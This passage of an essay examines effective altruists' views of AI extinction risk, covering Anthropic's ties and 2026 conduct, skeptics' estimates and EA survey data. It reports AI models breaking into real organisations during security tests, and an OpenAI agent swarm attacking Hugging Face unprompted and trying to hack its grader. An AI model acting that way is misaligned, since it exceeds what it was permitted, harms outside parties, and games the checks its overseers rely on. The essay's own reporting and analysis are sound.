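Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought both men had lumped together groups with different beliefs. He said that Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and others who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy had spent years thinking through misalignment in detail. In his view, Bensinger's charge of refusing to speculate was false when applied to them, but was a reasonably accurate simplification of Anthropic's position. Shlegeris guessed that Amodei sincerely puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, lower than the former Open Philanthropy staff do, and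 he called Amodei's view very bad.

If that guess is right, misalignment accounts for less than 5 of Amodei's 25 percentage points. Alexander accepted that Amodei doesn't find an AI takeover very plausible, but thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. Such a dictatorship would count as things going "really, really badly" without killing everyone. Amodei's estimate of the risk of extinction could therefore be lower than Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%.

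However, the 5% is one critic's guess at what Amodei believes. His published words are compatible with 3% or 30%, since either would be a real but not probable risk.

Bensinger apologised for his confusing wording and for sounding harsher than he intended. Alexander withdrew his suggestion that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Alexander seems right that Amodei isn't hiding his fears, though the 25% figure doesn't show that he shares MIRI's. Bensinger also had a point about the burden of proof. In January, Amodei had written that much stronger government action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, but MIRI thinks the first clear evidence may come too late.

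Participants in the thread also disagreed about how much of effective altruism's safety talent works at Anthropic. One claimed that more than half does, weighted by ability. Another doubted this, especially if the count included people in non-technical jobs. The first replied that they had kept spreadsheets over the years, checked the number with other people, and arrived at about 55%.

This is too weak to use as a statistic because it depends on one person's judgement of everyone's ability. Anthropic's employees also don't necessarily share its leaders' views. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%, more than twice the chance Shlegeris thinks Amodei would give for catastrophic misalignment.

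### The company's ties to effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders say it isn't an effective altruist company. Daniela Amodei, its president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said in the same article that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was not a theme of the organisation. Many effective altruists found these remarks evasive, given the company's many ties to the movement.

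| Kind of tie | Details |
|---|---|
| Early investors | Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest funders (a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud) |
| Pledges to charity | Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, and Askell was the 67th |
| Personal history | Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano, at a time when he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy |
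| Staff | Karnofsky joined in January 2025, and many early and senior employees identify as effective altruists |
| Founders' giving | The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their Anthropic equity |

Effective altruists helped to fund, staff and inspire Anthropic, but these ties don't show that it exists to serve the movement. Some of its fiercest critics are also effective altruists. One employee who accepts the label "effective altruist" described Anthropic as far more influenced by effective altruism than almost any other large company, but far less than the movement's own organisations. That seems about right. The Amodeis are entitled to reject the label, though Daniela Amodei's remark gave a poor idea of the company's history.

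The founders' pledge could matter more to the movement's future than any of the older ties. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion shares belonging to the seven founders on 30 September 2026, including some stock options. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's public offering in November, they would be worth about $141 billion, and the pledged 80% would come to about $113 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. The founders may give to other causes, and the share price may fall, but even the possibility of such large donations creates a conflict of interest for effective altruists who assess Anthropic's safety record or propose rules for AI companies.

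Another tie to effective altruism is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. In 2025, its members included Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action had long received grants through GiveWell. Trustees serve one-year terms, so that list may be out of date. Shah was still on the trust in October 2026, as its chair, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Financial Express says the trust is meant to have five members, with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

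The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board but can't itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Even if effective altruists filled every seat on the trust, they would have only indirect influence over how Anthropic builds its models.

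### Anthropic's conduct in 2026

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

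That argument is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for existing, but it makes the commitment much weaker. A promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic no longer has to stop in that situation. The change also hurts the Race to the Top, because other companies had copied the policy and could now weaken their own versions.

Over the summer, Anthropic was more willing to accept delays. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, though it did not pause all training.

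In September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

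He described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective", which is hard to reconcile with his January argument that AI systems are not single-minded. But he had also said in January that stronger evidence would justify stronger measures, and he changed his recommendation when he thought there was such evidence. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because, he says, the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

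His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and in October it agreed to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

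Anthropic filed its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly. He also read it as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that the company would not slow down further unless the whole industry did. If he read it correctly, Anthropic was telling investors that its business depends on recursive self-improvement, which its chief executive wanted to restrain.

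A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, postponing the main training of its next model from November to January. It said the delay was not a response to any safety incident. The company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work while continuing small-scale research.

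Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60–90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop.

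Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each would add 84 days, while Amodei's proposed law would add between 360 and 540. Even the longer delay might be too short to solve alignment, but it would give researchers an extra year or more. The 14-day rule is better understood as a trial, which is how Amodei presents it. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't mind and is some evidence that Anthropic could afford to do more.

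Amodei's political opponents, by contrast, object to his warnings about AI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and "doomerism". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call for a slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

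A commercial motive is possible. Some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, and strict rules could burden smaller rivals. But Amodei has asked for laws that would let regulators block Anthropic's own training runs, which is more than a company needs to look responsible. His political critics use "doomer" very loosely if it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Amodei, who is trying to build AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinks the odds of doing so safely are good.

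## Effective altruists who doubt the risk or put other causes first

Some effective altruists think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and would find Amodei's 25% estimate far too high. Others accept that the risk is real but would still give their next dollar to malaria prevention or chicken welfare. Different evidence would change the two groups' minds, though outsiders often treat both as AI sceptics. Proof that AI is dangerous should persuade the first group, but it might not persuade a donor who already accepts the danger and doubts that more money would reduce it.

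### Thorstad on weak evidence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is a well-informed critic of effective altruism. He has never been a member of the movement, though he donates to some of its causes, and he spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute on a contract that allotted half his time to longtermism. He told Pierson and Gibert on their podcast episode *David Thorstad* that he doesn't think existential risk is very high, or that the projects meant to reduce it do much good.

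Thorstad admires effective altruists for making philanthropy pay attention to evidence, but he thinks they gave up this strength when they turned to the far future. Researchers can test whether bednets prevent malaria, but they can't run a trial of human extinction. He also thinks that some effective altruist ideas about the far future came from transhumanism, an older movement that hopes to use technology to transcend human limits, and never had the kind of support he expects. On Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said he wants people to spend more time and money on pressing problems that affect the world today.

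But weak evidence should leave people uncertain, not confident that the risk is tiny. The philosopher Richard Chappell writes in *The basic argument for AI safety* that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. The appeal to uncertainty is a good reply to someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but it doesn't support an estimate of 50%, which needs evidence too.

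Thorstad also thinks that lobbying about extinction has done harm. He says it provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, and that the failure of a California bill left fraud and deepfake pornography without needed rules. Pierson answered that she saw plenty of jobs and grants in AI ethics unrelated to extinction. The California bill's failure also doesn't show that a narrower bill would have passed, which weakens Thorstad's example.

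### Why a high risk might make prevention less valuable

Thorstad argues in "High Risk, Low Reward" that if the pessimists are right about the risk, the longtermist case for reducing it is weaker. Suppose that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century and that each century humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries still to come is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. Eliminating all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises that number to 1/*r*.

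| Risk per century | Expected centuries | After making this century safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |

The gain is one century in both cases, because the survivors face the same danger in the next century. One century of human life is worth a great deal, but far less than the billions of years that longtermists often have in mind.

Longtermists can avoid this result by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in every later one, making this century safe adds about 20,000 centuries (0.2 × 100,000) to humanity's expected future. Almost all that value depends on the assumption about later centuries, which Thorstad counts among the movement's most speculative ideas.

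People who prioritise AI have a reason to make that assumption, since a well-aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from engineered plagues and other dangers for a very long time. But nobody knows whether it would, so Thorstad is right that little evidence supports the astronomical figures. His argument weakens the case based on people alive today much less. Removing a 20% risk of extinction this century would save 1.6 billion of them in expectation, whatever happens later. Thorstad has noticed that more effective altruists now argue for AI safety without relying on longtermism.

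### Doubts about long arguments

Some people who take the risk seriously are uneasy about the highest estimates. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which uses 80% by 2070 as its example, argues that people who believe in a danger look for arguments that it is real and pass them on, while people who don't believe in it mostly work on something else, so newcomers hear a one-sided selection. The essay adds that members of a close community may feel pressure to agree, and that the arguments for disaster are long chains of imprecise concepts, in which a mistake at any step may go unnoticed. The writer still thinks the risk is important.

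These are good reasons to lower an estimate of 80%, but they don't show by how much. Karnofsky is a partial counterexample to the worry about selection, since he came to the subject as a critic of MIRI.

Multiplying many probabilities can also make a risk look too small. In February 2026, the blogger Matthew Adelstein defended an estimate of 2.6%, reached by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. According to the listing for Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), the host, Liron Shapira, suspected a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". This fallacy involves dividing an event into many steps and giving each a middling probability, without asking how likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened. Ten steps at 70% each give about 3%, but raising each step to 90% gives about 35%, and few people can judge such steps accurately enough to know which figure to use.

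Adelstein also disagrees with Shapira about the technology. He thinks alignment may work by default, and his evidence is the success of current training, in which people rate a model's answers. MIRI would reply that good behaviour under supervision is little evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. Adelstein is an optimist by the standards of this debate, but his 2.6% estimate is still above Nanda's 1% threshold for making AI a priority.

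### Estimates of one in ten million

Vasco Grilo, who writes often on the forum, does think the risk is negligible. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was 10⁻⁷ a year, or about one in a million for the decade. By February 2026, Grilo's guess in *All of Vasco Grilo's Comments + Replies* had fallen to 10⁻⁷ for the next ten years combined. Adelstein's estimate is 260,000 times higher, though it covers a different period.

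Grilo worries about any person or AI system that has more power than everyone else combined, but puts the chance of this happening within ten years below 0.001%, a limit he calls "just a guess". For comparison, he cites Elon Musk's fortune of $765 billion, which is about 0.13% of global wealth by Grilo's own figure of $600 trillion. Another forum member, Tristan Katz, replied that early humans were also weaker than the rest of nature combined, until a jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* dominate it. An AI could copy and improve itself, which Musk can't. Katz's comparison doesn't show that such a jump is likely, but it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.999% sure it won't happen.

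Grilo has also bet on his view. In June 2024, he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, at the request of Greg Colbourn, who put the chance of doom given AGI at about 90%. Grilo paid first because nobody could collect after an extinction. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

The bet shows that Grilo is sincere, but it is a poor test of his estimate of the risk. He calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment, so someone who put the chance of extinction by 2027 at 20% could also have expected to gain by taking his side.

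The pseudonymous forum writer titotal is also dismissive of most stories about AI doom. A fellow member described titotal's and Grilo's estimates as closer to a person's lifetime risk of dying from lightning than from heart disease. But titotal worries about mediocre AI, and has written a story in which people's reliance on it leads to nuclear war. Titotal thinks this scenario is very unlikely too, but in some ways more plausible than the usual story about superintelligence.

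Others doubt that AGI will arrive soon. One forum member puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000 and says that effective altruists accept poor evidence about timelines. That complaint may be fair, but recent progress makes such confidence hard to defend. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which skilled forecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

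### A sceptic who changed his mind

In June 2025, Liam Robins published a low estimate of the risk in *My P(doom) is 2.76%*, setting out his assumptions in detail and inviting readers to criticise them (Robins 2025). He now gives that year's estimate as 3.38%. In August 2026, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, he explained in *My P(doom) is 17.42%* why he had raised his estimate (Robins 2026).

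Both times, he started with an "inside view", a probability worked out from the arguments themselves. It rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. He had become more confident that AGI was coming, and less hopeful that intelligence would make AI moral, after systems did things that they admitted were wrong. But he also took these incidents as evidence that dangers would appear gradually and that people would respond, so he raised the chance of humans catching and stopping a rogue AGI from 20% to 30%.

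Most of the increase came from a change of method. In 2025, he had reduced his inside view more than tenfold, partly because past predictions of doom had failed and AI developers seemed unworried. He now thinks that developers can see a risk and go ahead anyway. He kept only one adjustment, a 60% weight on the median forecast of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, who gave 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

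(0.6 × 0.88%) + (0.4 × 42.22%) = 17.42%.

If Robins had used this method with his old inside view, the result would have been about 15.5%, so new evidence accounts for only about two of the 14 percentage points by which his estimate rose. Robins says the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight he gave superforecasters in 2025, the same calculation would give about 9%.

Thorstad, Adelstein and Grilo made the statements above before the attack on Hugging Face, so the statements don't show whether the attack changed their minds. It gives Grilo some reason to raise his estimate, but the agents didn't come close to killing everyone, and even a thousandfold increase would raise his estimate to only 0.01%.

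### Doubts about the next dollar

One effective altruist who edits AI safety research for a living gives 10% of his income to the Against Malaria Foundation. He accepts a risk of about 6% that AI will destroy the world. Suppose some measure would cut that risk by a tenth, people have a 10% chance of identifying it, and they then have a 10% chance of carrying it out. The expected number of lives saved is

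8 billion × 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 480,000.

At $4,000 per life saved by bednets, the AI work is the better buy if it costs less than $1.92 billion. But he thinks both 10% chances are too generous, because new engineering rarely works the first time and any solution has to win over governments and companies that profit from moving quickly. If each chance were 3%, the AI work would be worth about $173 million, roughly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

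One reader found it odd that he was so sure both that AI will probably be safe by default and that, if it isn't, hardly anything will help. The reader put the chance of preventing a catastrophe closer to one in ten, which would make the work worth up to $192 billion on the same assumptions. That is a strong reply to someone who thinks the whole field is useless. But it doesn't measure what another $1,000 would achieve, which probably shrinks as large funders pay for the best projects.

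Commenters on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* had a similar dispute. One argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify what effective altruists now spend on AI. Another answered that whether it is enough depends on how likely such AI is in later decades and how large the other risks are each year. AI and nuclear disarmament compete for the same money, so spending more on disarmament would leave less for AI if transformative AI does arrive.

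Donors who want measurable results have another reason to prefer global health, because they can find out when a programme has failed and stop funding it. People who prioritise AI reply that requiring measurable results would also rule out work to prevent nuclear war. Some of their own work can now be measured too, such as Karnofsky's example of testing whether researchers can detect a deliberately deceptive model. But a successful test doesn't show how much the work lowers the risk of extinction.

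### The case for animals

Grilo once gave mostly to AI safety. By June 2024, 78% of his donations had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better use of money. Using other people's estimates, he calculated that a dollar spent persuading companies to treat chickens better would improve 8.2 years of a chicken's life. He expected his bet with Colbourn to produce an extra €8,000 for such work, enough to improve about 65,600 years of chicken life.

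Whether this does more good per dollar than saving human lives depends on how much a chicken's experience matters. Grilo considers weighting an animal's welfare by its number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.5. A chicken has very roughly 1/400 as many neurons as a human, so a year of its life would count for 1/20 of a human year if the power is 0.5, and 1/8,000 if it is 1.5. Grilo admits the uncertainty is huge. Someone who cares about animals could therefore accept his facts about chickens and still put AI first.

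Advocates of AI work also argue that whoever controls advanced AI will decide how animals live. Some extend the concern to digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences. One forum member warned that the future could be very bad if people treat such minds as they now treat livestock. These arguments give animal advocates a good reason to care about AI, though not mainly about human extinction.

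### The Existential Choices debate

The forum held a debate on some of these questions from 17 to 23 March 2025. The statement, given in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, was that the next person or dollar would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Members placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, without totals in the text.

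Even exact totals would be a poor measure of concern about AI, because "our" in the statement meant all intelligent life that began on Earth. If AI killed every human and built a lasting civilisation, that would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work therefore belonged on the "better futures" side. He expected few people who understood the question to agree with the statement. In the *Discussion Thread*, one person voted against the statement while saying that existential risk from AI "deserves most attention". Another ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly.

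Several voters supported work to prevent extinction mainly because they didn't know how else to improve the far future. One was uneasy about shaping the far future at all, because people a century ago would have chosen things that now seem wrong, but thought that most moral views at least favour preventing extinction. A voter on the other side noted that rich and influential people already worry about extinction, while farmed animal advocacy receives less than $200 million a year worldwide.

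Some voters doubted that a longer future would be better. One, who thinks only suffering matters, saw nothing bad in extinction itself. Another participant noted that other animals could go on suffering for millions of years without humans, so even this view doesn't clearly favour extinction. Another voter held a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only if it is better or worse for particular people. On this view, someone who is never born loses nothing, so the voter didn't mind whether humans died out in 500 years or 600.

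The same voter still supported preventing nuclear war, because such a war would kill people already alive. But someone with this view can't count trillions of future lives as a benefit of AI safety, so they have to compare it with bednets by how many people alive today each is likely to save.

One forum member thought the debate shouldn't have taken place. The critic argued that few projects would help with only one side of the question, and that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other losses could make effective altruists look out of touch with nearly everyone else trying to do good. The voter who opposed the statement while putting AI first illustrates the first point, since that person could easily fund the same alignment research as someone who voted the other way.

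## What surveys of effective altruists show

Most effective altruists who answer surveys think AI risk should be among the movement's highest priorities, but only about a third call it the top one. The best evidence is the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities now runs about every two years. In the 2024 edition, about 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave global health and poverty the same rating.

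### The 2024 survey

In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited anyone who identified with effective altruism or was involved in its community, "however loosely", to respond. They opened the survey on 9 December, gave people a link to share, and offered one randomly chosen respondent $1,000 to donate to charity. Of the 2,078 people who took part, about 1,850 rated the causes.

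Respondents rated how far effective altruists should prioritise each cause, on a five-point scale that Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, give in full for the 2022 edition:

1. It should get no resources.
2. It isn't a priority but should get some resources.
3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
4. It should be a near-top priority.
5. It should be the top priority.

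Nothing stops a respondent from calling several causes "the top priority". Rethink Charity, which ran the survey in 2019, found that about one in six of the people who named a top priority that year named more than one. The percentages below are therefore not shares of a vote. They come from the full 2024 results and from a summary by Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

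| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risks and global health had almost the same average rating, just below "near-top priority". Slightly more respondents put AI first than put global health first, but about 30% placed AI in one of the bottom three categories. Few respondents wanted to concentrate on a single problem. At least half thought that every cause on the list, including mental health and climate change, deserved significant resources.

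On average, respondents would give 35.0% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans and 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals. The longtermist category included global catastrophic risks in general, so AI would receive only part of the 35%.

A smaller survey a year earlier, with about 600 respondents, gives a better idea of AI's share. Elsey and Moss report that they wanted 23.2% of resources to go to AI risks, 16.0% to other existential risks, 29.7% to global health and development, and 18.7% to farm animals. The leaders surveyed in 2024 wanted a similar share for AI, 26.8%.

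### The split by engagement

How involved people are in effective altruism predicts their priorities better than their age, gender or ethnicity does. Rethink Priorities asks respondents to rate their own engagement on a five-point scale, and counts the top two levels as highly engaged. In 2024, the two groups divided the movement's resources differently:

| Share of resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
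|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help humans | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Highly engaged respondents also rated animal welfare higher, and wanted 26.1% of resources to go to near-term animal causes. Even this group wanted more than half of resources to go to people and animals alive now or in the near future.

In 2022, Elsey and Moss looked at which kind of cause each respondent rated highest. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one. Less engaged respondents leaned slightly towards near-term causes, with 31% giving their highest rating only to a near-term cause and 26% only to a longtermist one. The rest of each group gave their highest rating to both kinds or to neither. A journalist who interviews staff at the movement's organisations will therefore hear more concern about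 AI than one who interviews people who donate and read the newsletters.

People may become more concerned about AI as they learn more about it. Rethink Charity reported that 42% of respondents in 2019 said they had changed their main cause since joining effective altruism. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, a category that included existential risk.

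The difference could also arise because people who disagree lose interest. In the 2019 survey, differing views about causes were the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in effective altruism. In a later survey, 16% of those dissatisfied with the movement complained that it focused too much on AI, other existential risks or longtermism.

Funding may also contribute, because the questionnaire describes the highest level of engagement as helping to lead a group or working at an effective altruist organisation, and funders decide how many of those jobs involve AI. The surveys can't show how much each explanation matters, because people who leave the movement mostly stop answering.

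Engagement still predicts any one person's views poorly. In 2019, the odds of calling AI the top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for non-members, after adjusting for other differences. But Rethink Charity's models, which included membership of several groups, explained at most 11% of the variation in people's ratings of individual causes.

### How priorities have changed since 2015

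Global poverty was clearly the highest-rated cause in 2015. By 2017, according to Hurford and Barnett, fewer respondents considered it a top or near-top priority, and views of AI as a cause had become more favourable. In 2018, global poverty still led when Rethink Priorities combined AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks into one category, but by much less than it led any one of them.

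The 2019 results depend heavily on how the question was asked. Global poverty was the most popular individual cause, with 62% rating it a top or near-top priority, and climate change received slightly more top-priority ratings than AI. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and 32% chose global poverty. Many people who had given their top rating to biosecurity, nuclear security or climate change chose the long-term future, so the 41% reflects much more than concern about AI.

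Global poverty was still the highest-rated cause in 2020. By 2022, AI risk was rated about as highly, and in 2024 the two were rated equally. AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024, while climate change and mental health fell to their lowest ratings yet.

AI's rise in those two years is hard to attribute to members following funding, because funding for existential risk and the long-term future fell over the same period. ChatGPT was probably a bigger cause. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, while that year's survey was under way.

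The trend doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because different people answer each time. Rethink Priorities could trace only about a quarter of its 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. Some of the others may have answered without identifying themselves, but many probably didn't answer at all. The number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 to 1,850. If people who cared most about poverty were more likely to stop responding, AI's average rating would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

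The results are also old for a subject that changes this quickly. Respondents answered before 80,000 Hours shifted its new work towards AGI in 2025, and well before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rethink Priorities planned its next full survey for 2026, but the publications of Moss, who leads its survey work, included no later edition as of June that year. Concern about AI has probably grown since the 2024 survey, but there is no comparable figure to confirm it.

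### What the EA Survey cannot show

Rethink Priorities asked respondents how much priority "AI risks" should receive, not how likely AI is to cause human extinction. It left them to decide which risks to include, so someone who mainly fears an AI-enabled dictatorship or the suffering of digital minds could give AI the highest rating.

The rating also depends on what people think they can do about the danger. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 90% might give AI a low rating because they think only a treaty would help and effective altruists can't get one, while someone who puts it at 2% might call AI the top priority. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence of widespread concern, but it doesn't directly measure how many respondents expect disaster.

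In 2022, 66% of survey respondents agreed that they were comfortable supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions", and 19% disagreed. Those who agreed also tended to rate AI risk higher. This fits the idea that many people work on AI without thinking catastrophe is likely, but it's weak evidence because the question was about projects with a small chance of succeeding, which could include attempts to prevent a very likely disaster.

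Survey respondents are also self-selected. Rethink Priorities can't check whether they are typical, because the movement has no membership list, but it suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part. The way respondents are recruited may also affect the results. In one edition, the EA Forum referred the most people, followed by 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI as the most pressing problem.

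Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* tests how much an earlier edition's results depend on who took part. It compares people who came from different websites, and people who were more or less willing to respond, but the researchers consider the resulting ranges too wide.

For engagement, a rough correction is possible. The 2024 averages imply that about 58% of respondents were highly engaged. Suppose that the true figure for the whole movement is only 20%, and that the respondents in each group are typical of it. The average share for longtermist causes would then be

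(0.2 × 38.9%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 31.5%,

compared with 35.0% in the survey. Near-term human causes would receive 42.6% instead of 36.6%. Global health would have a clearer lead over longtermist causes, but these would still receive nearly a third of the total. The calculation can't correct for people who left the movement or who never accepted the label.

### AE Studio's different result

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and reported in 2024 that they found AI risk less promising than global health and animal welfare. This seems to contradict the EA Survey.

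AE Studio recruited people through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. It wanted people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, so its respondents were more active on average than those in the EA Survey. On a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising", they rated AI risk 3.84 on average, a little below "somewhat promising". But only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed.

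Rethink Priorities objected that its own surveys showed the opposite pattern among active members. More than 500 of its respondents worked at effective altruist organisations, and about 800 did direct work on a cause. Both groups gave their highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity.

The results differ partly because the questions are worded differently. Someone can call every cause "very promising" without deciding which should get more money. The EA Survey asks about priorities and describes most of its ratings in terms of resources. "Promising" may also suggest a young field with room to grow, or one where results seem likely. A person who thinks AI is the greatest danger but sees few good projects could reasonably call it a high priority but only somewhat promising. Rethink Priorities pointed out that the "young field" reading can't explain why global health, one of the oldest causes,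 was rated so highly.

AE Studio's choice of sample may matter more. It surveyed technical alignment researchers separately and excluded them from this survey. This removed many of the effective altruists most likely to favour AI risk as a cause but kept people working on global health and animals, so the results probably make AI risk look less popular within the movement than it is.

The exclusion also complicates AE Studio's finding that effective altruists overestimate one another's concern about AI. Respondents predicted that the community would give AI risk an average of 4.43, while the actual average was 3.84. But they were predicting the views of the whole community, which includes alignment researchers, so their guess may have been more accurate than the gap suggests.

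The EA Survey is the better guide to how effective altruists would divide resources, and AE Studio's own researchers said they would give it more weight for practical decisions. AE Studio and the organisation that runs the EA Survey agreed that a significant minority thinks the movement has shifted too far towards AI and longtermism.

### Alignment researchers in the same project

AE Studio's other survey reached about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. About 80% were receiving funding for their work. They generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. Most did not expect AGI within five years, although they thought their colleagues did.

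About two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. One reader noted that the question combined two quite different policies, so the result doesn't show how many wanted a complete halt. Another reader used AE Studio's public data to calculate that support was about 55% among researchers who had published an alignment paper and 75% among those who hadn't.

The second reader had taken the survey after seeing it promoted in an online group for AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money and could receive the $40 donations. He wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only seven respondents said they were involved with the programme, and that its main findings held up when it filtered the data in different ways.

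These researchers were pessimistic about the progress of their field, but AE Studio did not report how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

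## What surveys of AI safety researchers and leaders show

People who lead work on AI safety typically put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at about 25%. AI researchers in general typically give 5–10% for a similar outcome, and skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The groups answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

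### The leaders' survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who consented.

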